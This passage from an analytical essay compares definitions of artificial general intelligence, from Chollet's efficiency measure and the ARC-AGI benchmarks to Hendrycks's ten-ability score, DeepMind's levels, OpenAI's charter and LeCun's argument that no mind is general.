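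The formula doesn't include time or computation, so a system that takes a century to learn from three examples gets the same score as one that takes a minute. Chollet mentions that other versions could include computation, time, energy and risk, but he thought efficient use of information was the most useful thing to measure in 2019.

### Learning cheaply and learning at all

Neither Chollet's formula nor the acquisition definition sets a deadline for learning a skill. Chollet's formula gives a system a lower score the more information it needs to learn, while the acquisition definition depends only on whether the agent would ever acquire the skill. Chollet also recommends assessing what a system can learn to do, and how good it could become, separately from how efficiently it learns, but he doesn't call either of these intelligence.

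The two definitions can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose there are three tasks: playing draughts, reading maps and speaking Finnish. A fast learner picks up draughts and map reading with a ratio of 2.5 each, but its design prevents it from ever learning Finnish. A slow learner acquires all three with a ratio of 0.5. If each task's value and required skill are 1, the fast learner averages about 1.67 and the slow learner 0.5. Under the acquisition definition, with these three tasks as the class of capabilities, the slow learner is generally intelligent and the fast learner isn't.

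Chollet would object to including Finnish, because he recommends comparing systems only on tasks they can all learn. Without Finnish, the gap widens to 2.5 against 0.5. An employer who needs a draughts player by Friday should hire the fast learner, but someone who wants to know what an agent might be able to do in thirty years has more reason to ask about the slow one.

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on his ideas. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition combines the two requirements, and neither learner in the example would meet it.

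### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Nobody can calculate the terms of the formula, since they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so Chollet proposed holding most of them roughly constant. He argued that a good test should give all test-takers the same few examples, rely only on knowledge they share, and use tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen.

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to get every square right. The puzzles use no words or arrows. They rely only on ideas about objects, purposeful agents, small numbers and simple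 geometry, which humans are born with according to the psychological theory of Core Knowledge.

For several years this was hard for machines. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The first-prize entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5%. ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and that year's winning team scored 24%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, by November 2026 the leading models scored 98.5% on the original test and up to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

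ARC Prize believes that part of this improvement came from training models on ARC-like puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. A model can invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, and its developers can then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, few puzzles of that kind are unfamiliar to the model. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

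### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize made 25 games public and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition.

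The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. This is a practical version of the comparison Chollet makes with Kolmogorov complexity.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) includes an estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

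The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. ARC Prize stops commercial models at five times the baseline to save money. An AI that doesn't finish a level scores zero on it.

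Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%. It can't make up for the missing levels by using fewer actions than the baseline on the others, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

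As published, the equation above would allow a score of 132% on a single level, but ARC Prize gives the maximum as 115%. The version in *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, applies the cap after squaring, which gives 115%. The discrepancy affects only levels where the AI beats the human baseline.

The number of actions is a rough substitute for experience as Chollet defines it, because an action counts the same whether it reveals how the whole game works or nothing at all. The count leaves out internal reasoning, as his formula does, so an AI can reason for as long as its operators will pay.

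### From half a percent to a hundred

| Date (2026) | Model | Conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official test | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | not broken down by harness | 97.46% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | not broken down by harness | 100.00% |

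The March figure, from an April revision of ARC Prize's paper, was the best at the test's release. The July figure is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also passed 97% in November.

Other recent models did well on the original puzzles but very poorly on the games. In ARC Prize's table, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% and 5.81%. Doing well on one unfamiliar-looking test evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on another, even when the same people designed both.

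In its best runs, which used the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It found instead that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

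The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, or around $340 per game over 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Scores are much lower when computation is scarce. Programs in the Kaggle competition get one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. The games are different, so the comparison is only approximate.

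### Where the system ends

A harness is the software around a model that shows it each frame, passes on its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every model and lets the model select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories so they fit in the model's input.

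In July, OpenAI had complained that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The model kept access to its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI turned on two memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

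ARC Prize had good reason to be suspicious of harnesses. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but in another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that clever strategies for familiar games don't transfer to unfamiliar ones. It also published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so its skill comes from the recorded moves rather than from learning the games.

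Some choices are harder to classify. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't specify how to present a game to the model. A harness could supply a picture, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of the latest changes. A list of objects gives the model some of the information that Chollet expected a test-taker to work out from its own knowledge of objects.

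Chollet's formula counts everything inside the system at the start as part of $A_0$, so a harness containing tips about the games raises the system's priors. A memory that preserves the model's own reasoning contains nothing about a game the model hasn't played yet, so it adds almost nothing to those priors. By that standard, the Provider Adapter doesn't supply skill the way a strategy guide does. The Standard harness slows the model's learning because the model has to rediscover things it had already worked out.

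TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning turned off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. That shows how much memory matters, but the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, on the easier public games, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the models.

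The 62.7% and the 99.9% are scores for two different systems that contain the same model. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with a rival under identical conditions, while the 99.9% is better for predicting what Astra can learn in practice, because people will normally use it with its memory turned on. The model alone has no score because it can't play without a harness.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. In Chollet's terms, these are skill programs, which an intelligent system is supposed to produce. The harness provided the ability to run code, but Astra wrote the programs itself, so it would be odd to discount them as outside help.

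### Priors that nobody can weigh

The most serious objection to Chollet's measure is that nobody knows what a trained model's priors are. He admits that quantifying priors fully would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar ones. That was reasonable for hand-written programs. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and nobody can say how much of the solution to a particular game is already in its weights. It would be equally hard to say how much of a human player's skill comes from evolution, childhood or other games.

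ARC Prize responds by controlling the tasks instead of measuring the model. It keeps most games secret, makes the secret ones different from the public ones, and avoids anything resembling an existing video game. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train on thousands of games of the same general type. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and says its official leaderboard discounts it as far as possible. The scores rose from 0.50% to 100% in eight months, but nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from better learners and how much from practice at this kind of game.

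Human test-takers create a similar but smaller problem. They had never seen ARC-AGI-3, but most had presumably pressed keys before to see what happens on a screen. If a model needs extra training to learn that this is sensible, part of that training makes up for experience the humans already had.

### One kind of puzzle

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may look back on Astra as the moment when AGI arrived. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, saying that its ARC-AGI-3 games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Every game takes place on a small grid, waits for the player to move, and has a fixed way to win. By ARC Prize's definition, Astra has shown human-level efficiency in one kind of game, but hasn't shown that it can acquire *any* skill a human can.

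ARC Prize says in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games demand the same handling of novelty, ambiguity and planning as real tasks do. This is plausible, but Chollet said in 2019 that a test's designers should establish statistically how well success on it predicts success at a range of real tasks. Until someone does this for ARC-AGI-3, low scores are more informative than high ones. If a model can't learn a game that most people find manageable, it lacks some ability that they have, but it might learn every game and still be unable to learn bookkeeping.

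### Whose tasks

Chollet acknowledges that the scope of his measure depends on human interests, because someone has to decide which tasks matter and by how much. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks unrelated to human life. An animal that could learn to navigate by smell better than any person might get no credit for that ability.

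Chollet replies that intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing a range by including every computable environment, but they still needed a reference machine, which determines how much each environment counts. Chollet's task values at least make the choice explicit. The acquisition definition also requires choosing a class of capabilities $C$, but it needs no weights because the agent must be able to acquire everything in the class.

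Limiting the test to tasks humans can learn also makes a human baseline possible. ARC Prize could ask five hundred people to play its games and count their moves. If no human could learn the tasks, an examiner could compare two machines with each other, but couldn't say whether either learned efficiently by any standard people already understand.

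## General intelligence as what a system can already do

Several well-known definitions of AGI depend only on how many things a system can do now and how well it does them. Chollet, by contrast, gives a system little credit for skill that its developers produced with training data. Definitions based on current ability better suit a hospital that needs X-rays read now, because it has no reason to care where the skill came from. These definitions differ over which tasks to include and whom to compare the system with.

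### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive skills. It lists those skills using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of human test results. Psychologists give many people a variety of tests and use factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. They take each group as evidence of a separate ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as tracing a path through a maze at the bottom.

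The paper adapts this scheme into ten abilities worth 10% each. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
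| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain new information. An evaluator might ask the system for the name of someone it met yesterday, or tell it to format a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. They were better at retrieving what they had learned in training, though both earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts.

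In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gave scores only for these two models, so the 57% score is a poor guide to models newer than GPT-5.

No person could have GPT-5's profile of scores. Someone who had never been able to store new memories would not have learned calculus, so an examiner can infer something about a person's memory from her mathematics score. GPT-5 could get full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage because its training had put the mathematics into its weights and then ended. Psychologists worked out what to infer from test scores by testing people, and some of those inferences fail for machines.

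Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can be misleading, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. They weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would prevent strengths from making up for a weakness, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero, which would hide the progress between them.

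### From emerging to superhuman

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance on most tasks in its range | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
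|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
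| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

*Levels of AGI* (2023) describes "Competent AGI" as the level closest to what most people had meant by "AGI". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts that meaning and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

"General enough" is hard to define with only two categories. A system that could do two hundred unrelated office tasks and nothing else would fit neither category well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-category scheme for this reason. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several levels of generality, one of which requires an agent to operate across most human cognitive domains.

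Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, though they say it will probably be very high but below 100%. To show that a system isn't an AGI at some level, testers only have to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. If the system passes nearly everything, including new tasks that the testers keep adding, Morris and colleagues would assume that its remaining failures are too unusual to matter. Under the acquisition definition, failures can't rule out general intelligence unless there is a deadline, because the system might still learn the tasks later.

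### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is less demanding than "every job", the version the podcast interviewer gave Sutskever, but no single human comes close to meeting it. A surgeon who outperforms other surgeons is still a poor electrician, so the charter's definition is more like a description of a whole workforce than of one mind.

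Wages give this definition a rough yardstick. However, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the definition leaves open which occupations count and how much supervision or expense is acceptable. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In the expert surveys that the paper cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

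Economic definitions can also confuse what a system can do with what it is currently used for. A system might diagnose illness better than any doctor but do no medical work because no country will license it. Morris and colleagues therefore want to count the work a system could do, whether or not it is allowed to. Some forecasters similarly ask whether AI could automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, regardless of whether employers adopt it.

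Profit is an even worse measure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. In Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test", an AI receives $100,000 and must make $1 million within several months. An AI could pass a single run of this test with one lucky bet.

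### Why start from present skill

The economic definitions are the weakest of the three, but their supporters are right that people usually need to know what a system can do today. An employer can find this out without a theory of intelligence, by testing the system on last month's invoices. Regulators may have even less use for such a theory. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that policy should depend on whether systems can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, match expert virologists or do AI research without people. They say a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes.

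A regulator who tests only a system's present skills may act too late. If a system fails a virology test in March but could learn the subject from a library by April, what it could learn should affect the decision to release it.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure breadth of performance instead of looking for a hidden trait called intelligence. They found that models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. They also reject fixed lists of tasks. In their example, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that fails at polo, while another optimises for all three sports and succeeds.

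But the successful engineer knew about polo from the start, so the example doesn't show how to prepare a robot for a sport that nobody has invented. Dhar and colleagues add a result from learning theory, that testing on many tasks gives stronger guarantees about unseen tasks when these come from the same distribution. Judging whether a system could learn an entirely new kind of work requires evidence about its learning.

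The best answer to this problem is to test learning along with everything else. Morris and colleagues already call learning essential, because developers can't optimise a system for every possible use in advance. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), goes further and makes learning one of the ten faculties into which it divides cognition. This faculty includes learning from rewards, from practice and by watching others, as well as learning languages. Shane Legg, one of the co-authors, also worked on the levels paper and had defined universal intelligence with Hutter in 2007.

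They propose giving private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of those adults a system beats on each faculty. They don't combine the ten results into a total score. If a system falls behind humans on learning, it hasn't matched human generality, however good it is at mathematics. This seems a better way to treat learning than making it a tenth of a total score.

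So far the framework contains only profiles of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in several areas, including learning. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to help build the missing tests. Even a good learning test will have a time limit, so it can't distinguish a system that would need three years to learn a skill from one that would never learn it.

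### The novice and the amnesiac

Someone who holds the acquisition view will object that a system can score well on a fixed list of abilities by being prepared for it. Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit this by describing kinds of task rather than specific questions, so that evaluators can reword questions or write new ones. As with ARC Prize's secret games, developers can still train a system for these kinds of task. The employer may be happy with the resulting system, but its performance is weak evidence about an eleventh ability that nobody trained it for.

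The untrained adult from the first section can rank below a system that can't learn, just as the fifteen-year-old ranked below a tax program. Suppose she never got past arithmetic, which loses her 8 of the 10 points for mathematics, and gets half marks for general knowledge and full marks for everything else. Her total is 87%. A language model with fixed weights that got full marks for everything except storing new memories would score 90%. Three years of evening classes might take her to 100%, while the model would still be at 90%.

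GPT-5's score of 57% would have been far below hers, so in 2025 the list happened to agree with the acquisition view that she was more intelligent. That could change as developers improve a model's other abilities.

She may do much worse on the DeepMind levels. Above the first level, she is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so her surgery is measured against that of surgeons and her Finnish against that of Finnish speakers. If most of the tasks are like these, she is "Emerging", the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023. If most are everyday tasks, she might be "Competent". The charter's definition doesn't count her ability to learn a trade, and she would still not meet it after learning one.

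It is hard to decide whether the language model's notes count as long-term memory. The operators could add a file to its input each morning that includes the name of the person it met yesterday, and with good enough notes it might answer every sample question about long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that relying on very long inputs is inefficient and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

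The notes should count as a limited form of learning, because a system that uses them can do things tomorrow that it couldn't do yesterday. But learning a profession takes far more than remembering an address. A longer test would show whether the model can use its notes to build up a difficult skill over several months, and it would be useful under either definition.

### One claim, several verdicts

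Between 2023 and 2025, people commonly claimed that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones checks this kind of claim against several definitions.

| What the definition counts | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | AGI, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Economically valuable work | undecided without evidence about jobs |
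| Levels of performance and generality | "Emerging" |
| The full range of an educated adult's abilities | not AGI, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | not AGI, because the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |

A sixth position, that "AGI" has no single agreed meaning, gives no verdict. Aguilera Briones also grades the definitions on how well they would work as public standards, using criteria such as whether they specify a test and a comparison group. None gets the top grade on every criterion, and the definition based on performance on chosen tasks does worst of the five. These grades are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says that others still need to check them.

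These verdicts are about different systems. The memory result is for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the "Emerging" rating is for chatbots from 2023, and the 24% is the score of a competition entry that leading models have since far surpassed.

Whether GPT-5 counts as generally intelligent depends on which abilities the standard includes. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so it passes if only those are required, but it fails with 57% if the standard covers all ten abilities. Both standards compare it with a well-educated adult, and further experiments on GPT-5 could not settle which one to use.

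People who prefer the easier standard can complain that the harder one raises the requirements as systems come close to meeting them. They may ask why a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should also need an adult's memory. Aguilera Briones doesn't try to refute them, but replies that they are arguing about which definition to adopt, and that they should do so openly and disclose what they stand to gain. The same applies to OpenAI, which wrote the definition in its charter and can revise it.

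## The view that no mind is general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks humans are specialists who can't see how narrow their specialty is. He therefore disagrees with people who ask whether GPT-5 is as general as a well-educated adult, since they usually assume that the adult is general.

### A podcast and two replies

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, rejected the idea of general intelligence on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (15 December 2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that our own generality is "simply an illusion".

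His main example was chess. A good player has to explore a tree of possible continuations, and human brains are too slow and have too little memory to explore much of it. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers have done calculus for decades, but no robot can do what a cat does.

LeCun had been making another argument for years. According to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he told an audience that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine. In the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time at Meta, he illustrates this with a container of gas. Physicists describe the gas with a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature. A full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule,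 and physicists call what they don't know about these "entropy" or "heat". LeCun says the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that our brains aren't wired to perceive. He can't give an example, because people could grasp any structure he could describe.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the data it learns from. But he said that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, may not play perfectly,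 he said, but he has finite memory and limited time for each move. Elon Musk posted that "Demis is right".

Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun answered by calling the disagreement largely semantic and objecting to the use of "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

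Hassabis uses "general" in a sense very close to the acquisition definition, with everything computable as the class of capabilities. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author read him the same way in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They take "universal" to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, as Legg and Hutter do, and "general" to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They say that humans can do neither.

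### Folded paper and the chess clock

LeCun conceded very little by granting that the brain is Turing complete, since Rule 110, which only updates a row of black and white cells, is too. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build an Origami Computer* (2024) describes a proof by Inna Zakharevich and Thomas Hull that folding paper can compute anything a computer can. According to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of such systems, almost any sufficiently complicated system may be Turing complete by accident unless its designers carefully prevent it.

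A sheet of paper doesn't learn, though, and somebody has to work out where to fold it. Hassabis, like Deutsch, therefore also needs the claim that a brain can find the right program as well as run it. His "in theory" is defensible whenever there is a test for a correct answer, because a person with unlimited paper and time could do the first section's exhaustive search by hand.

Chess raises a different difficulty because its rules limit how long a player may think. Suppose an engine examines ten million positions before each move. A person could copy its calculations with pencil and paper, but at one position per minute, each move would take about 19 years. The phrase "given enough time" in the acquisition definition allows unlimited time for *learning*, but it doesn't change the conditions under which the agent must then perform. If the capability is to play as well as the engine under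 tournament rules and without help, probably no human could acquire it in a million years of practice.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that if we had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. His example refutes the claim that an unaided human could acquire any capability, but not the same claim about humans with tools. People designed the gadget, so humans can win at chess by building a machine. Whether that counts as a human capability depends on what help the definition allows.

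### A million nerve fibres

LeCun gives a calculation for his claim about possible functions in the AI Podcast interview. About a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the brain receives about a million bits from each eye at any moment. Recognising something, such as a face, means answering yes to some patterns of bits and no to the rest. Each way of assigning the answers is a Boolean function.

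With only three fibres there would be $2^3 = 8$ patterns, and since each could get either answer, $2^8 = 256$ functions. With a million fibres there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns, or about $10^{301{,}030}$, and the number of functions is

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 2^{10^{301{,}030}}.$$

The transcript of the interview gives the number of functions as $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is really the number of patterns. The slip matters because the argument would fail with the smaller number. If a complete description of a brain takes $10^{16}$ bits, which is a generous estimate, there are at most $2^{10^{16}}$ different brains. That is far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, so counting couldn't rule out a brain for every function. With the correct number, counting shows that nearly all of the functions are beyond every possible human brain.

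No computer could compute most of these functions either. The shortest description of a typical one is roughly as long as a table with one entry for each of the $10^{301{,}030}$ patterns, and no computer could store that table, because the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The calculation therefore makes humans "ridiculously specialised", as LeCun puts it, only in a sense that applies equally to Deep Blue and to any machine that anyone will ever build, so it doesn't show whether humans are more general than Deep Blue.

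Most of these functions also seem useless. A useful function usually gives the same answer for two pictures that differ by a single dot, while a typical one gives unrelated answers, as if someone had tossed a coin for each picture. Every one of them is still computable, because a program can look up the answers in a finite table. Hassabis says that a general system could learn anything computable given enough memory, but some of these functions would require more memory than could fit in the universe.

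LeCun's better argument in the same interview is a thought experiment in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that scrambles the fibres in a fixed, random order. The device loses no information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where most connections are local. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

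He is probably right, and his argument, unlike the counting argument, identifies something particular about brains. A learner that assumed nothing about which inputs were neighbours would do equally well with the fibres scrambled or unscrambled, but even with them unscrambled it would probably need far more experience than a baby does. The brain learns to see quickly because it is built for a world where nearby things are usually related. However, neighbouring fibres tend to be active at the same time, so someone with recordings from the child's nerve might be able to work out the original order and build a second device to restore it. The visual cortex is specialised, but people with enough engineering may be able to get around that.

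### No free lunch

Hassabis and LeCun both refer to the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert published a version for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, a version for search in 1997. Roughly, under the learning version, all learning methods are equally good at predicting unseen cases if every possible way those cases could turn out counts equally.

Suppose a box has four buttons. A learner has pressed two of them, and both rang a bell. It now has to predict what the other two will do. There are four possibilities, and this table shows how many correct predictions three different learners would make in each.

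| What buttons 3 and 4 do | Learner predicts both ring | Learner predicts neither rings | Learner predicts only 3 rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| both ring | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| only 3 rings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| only 4 rings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| neither rings | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner averages one correct prediction out of two, which is what it would get by tossing a coin. The same thing happens with any number of unseen cases. If $U$ is the set of unseen cases, $f$ is one way of labelling them, and $h(x)$ is the learner's prediction for case $x$, then

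$$\frac{1}{2^{|U|}}\sum_{f}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U}\big[h(x)=f(x)\big] = \frac{1}{2},$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reason is simple. Whatever the learner predicts for a case, exactly half of the labellings agree with it.

But counting every labelling equally is a strong assumption. It means the first two buttons provide no information about the others, as if the maker had tossed a coin for each one. Most boxes aren't like that. If there is a 70% chance that both remaining buttons ring and a 10% chance of each other possibility, the learner that expects the pattern to continue averages 1.6 correct predictions. The one that expects silence averages 0.4, and the one that expects only the third button to ring still averages 1. If somebody built the box to fool people, so that both remaining buttons have a 70% chance of staying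 silent, the first two averages swap.

The theorem therefore proves that a learner can't beat guessing without making some assumption about the world, and that any assumption is bad in some possible world. It doesn't prove that an assumption suited to our world must be narrow. For example, expecting simple patterns to continue helps a learner with subjects as different as berries, tides and grammar.

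The acquisition definition can also avoid this objection because the theorem covers only cases the learner hasn't seen. A learner that is allowed to press the other two buttons will soon know what all four do. This takes a few seconds with four buttons and is infeasible with $10^{301{,}030}$ patterns, but in both cases the obstacle is the time it takes to check them all.

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun draws a stronger conclusion from these theorems, that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This goes beyond the theorems, which compare averages and don't count tasks. His calculation about nerve fibres supports the claim better. But even if the claim is true, a small share of all possible tasks could include every task that anyone has ever cared about.

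Goldfeder and colleagues give an informal version based on energy. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it. This is a good reason not to build a machine that already has every skill. It is a much weaker objection to a machine that *could* acquire any skill, because that machine doesn't have to use energy learning Finnish until someone needs it. The argument also assumes that tasks have little in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they compete for the same parts of a model.

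### Problems and mysteries

All of these obstacles only increase the time, memory or data needed to acquire a capability. Some philosophers think there are also things that humans could never understand, however much time, memory and data they had. If the acquisition definition applies to humans and counts understanding as a capability, any such thing would be a direct counterexample, because there would be a capability $c$ with no finite $t_c$.

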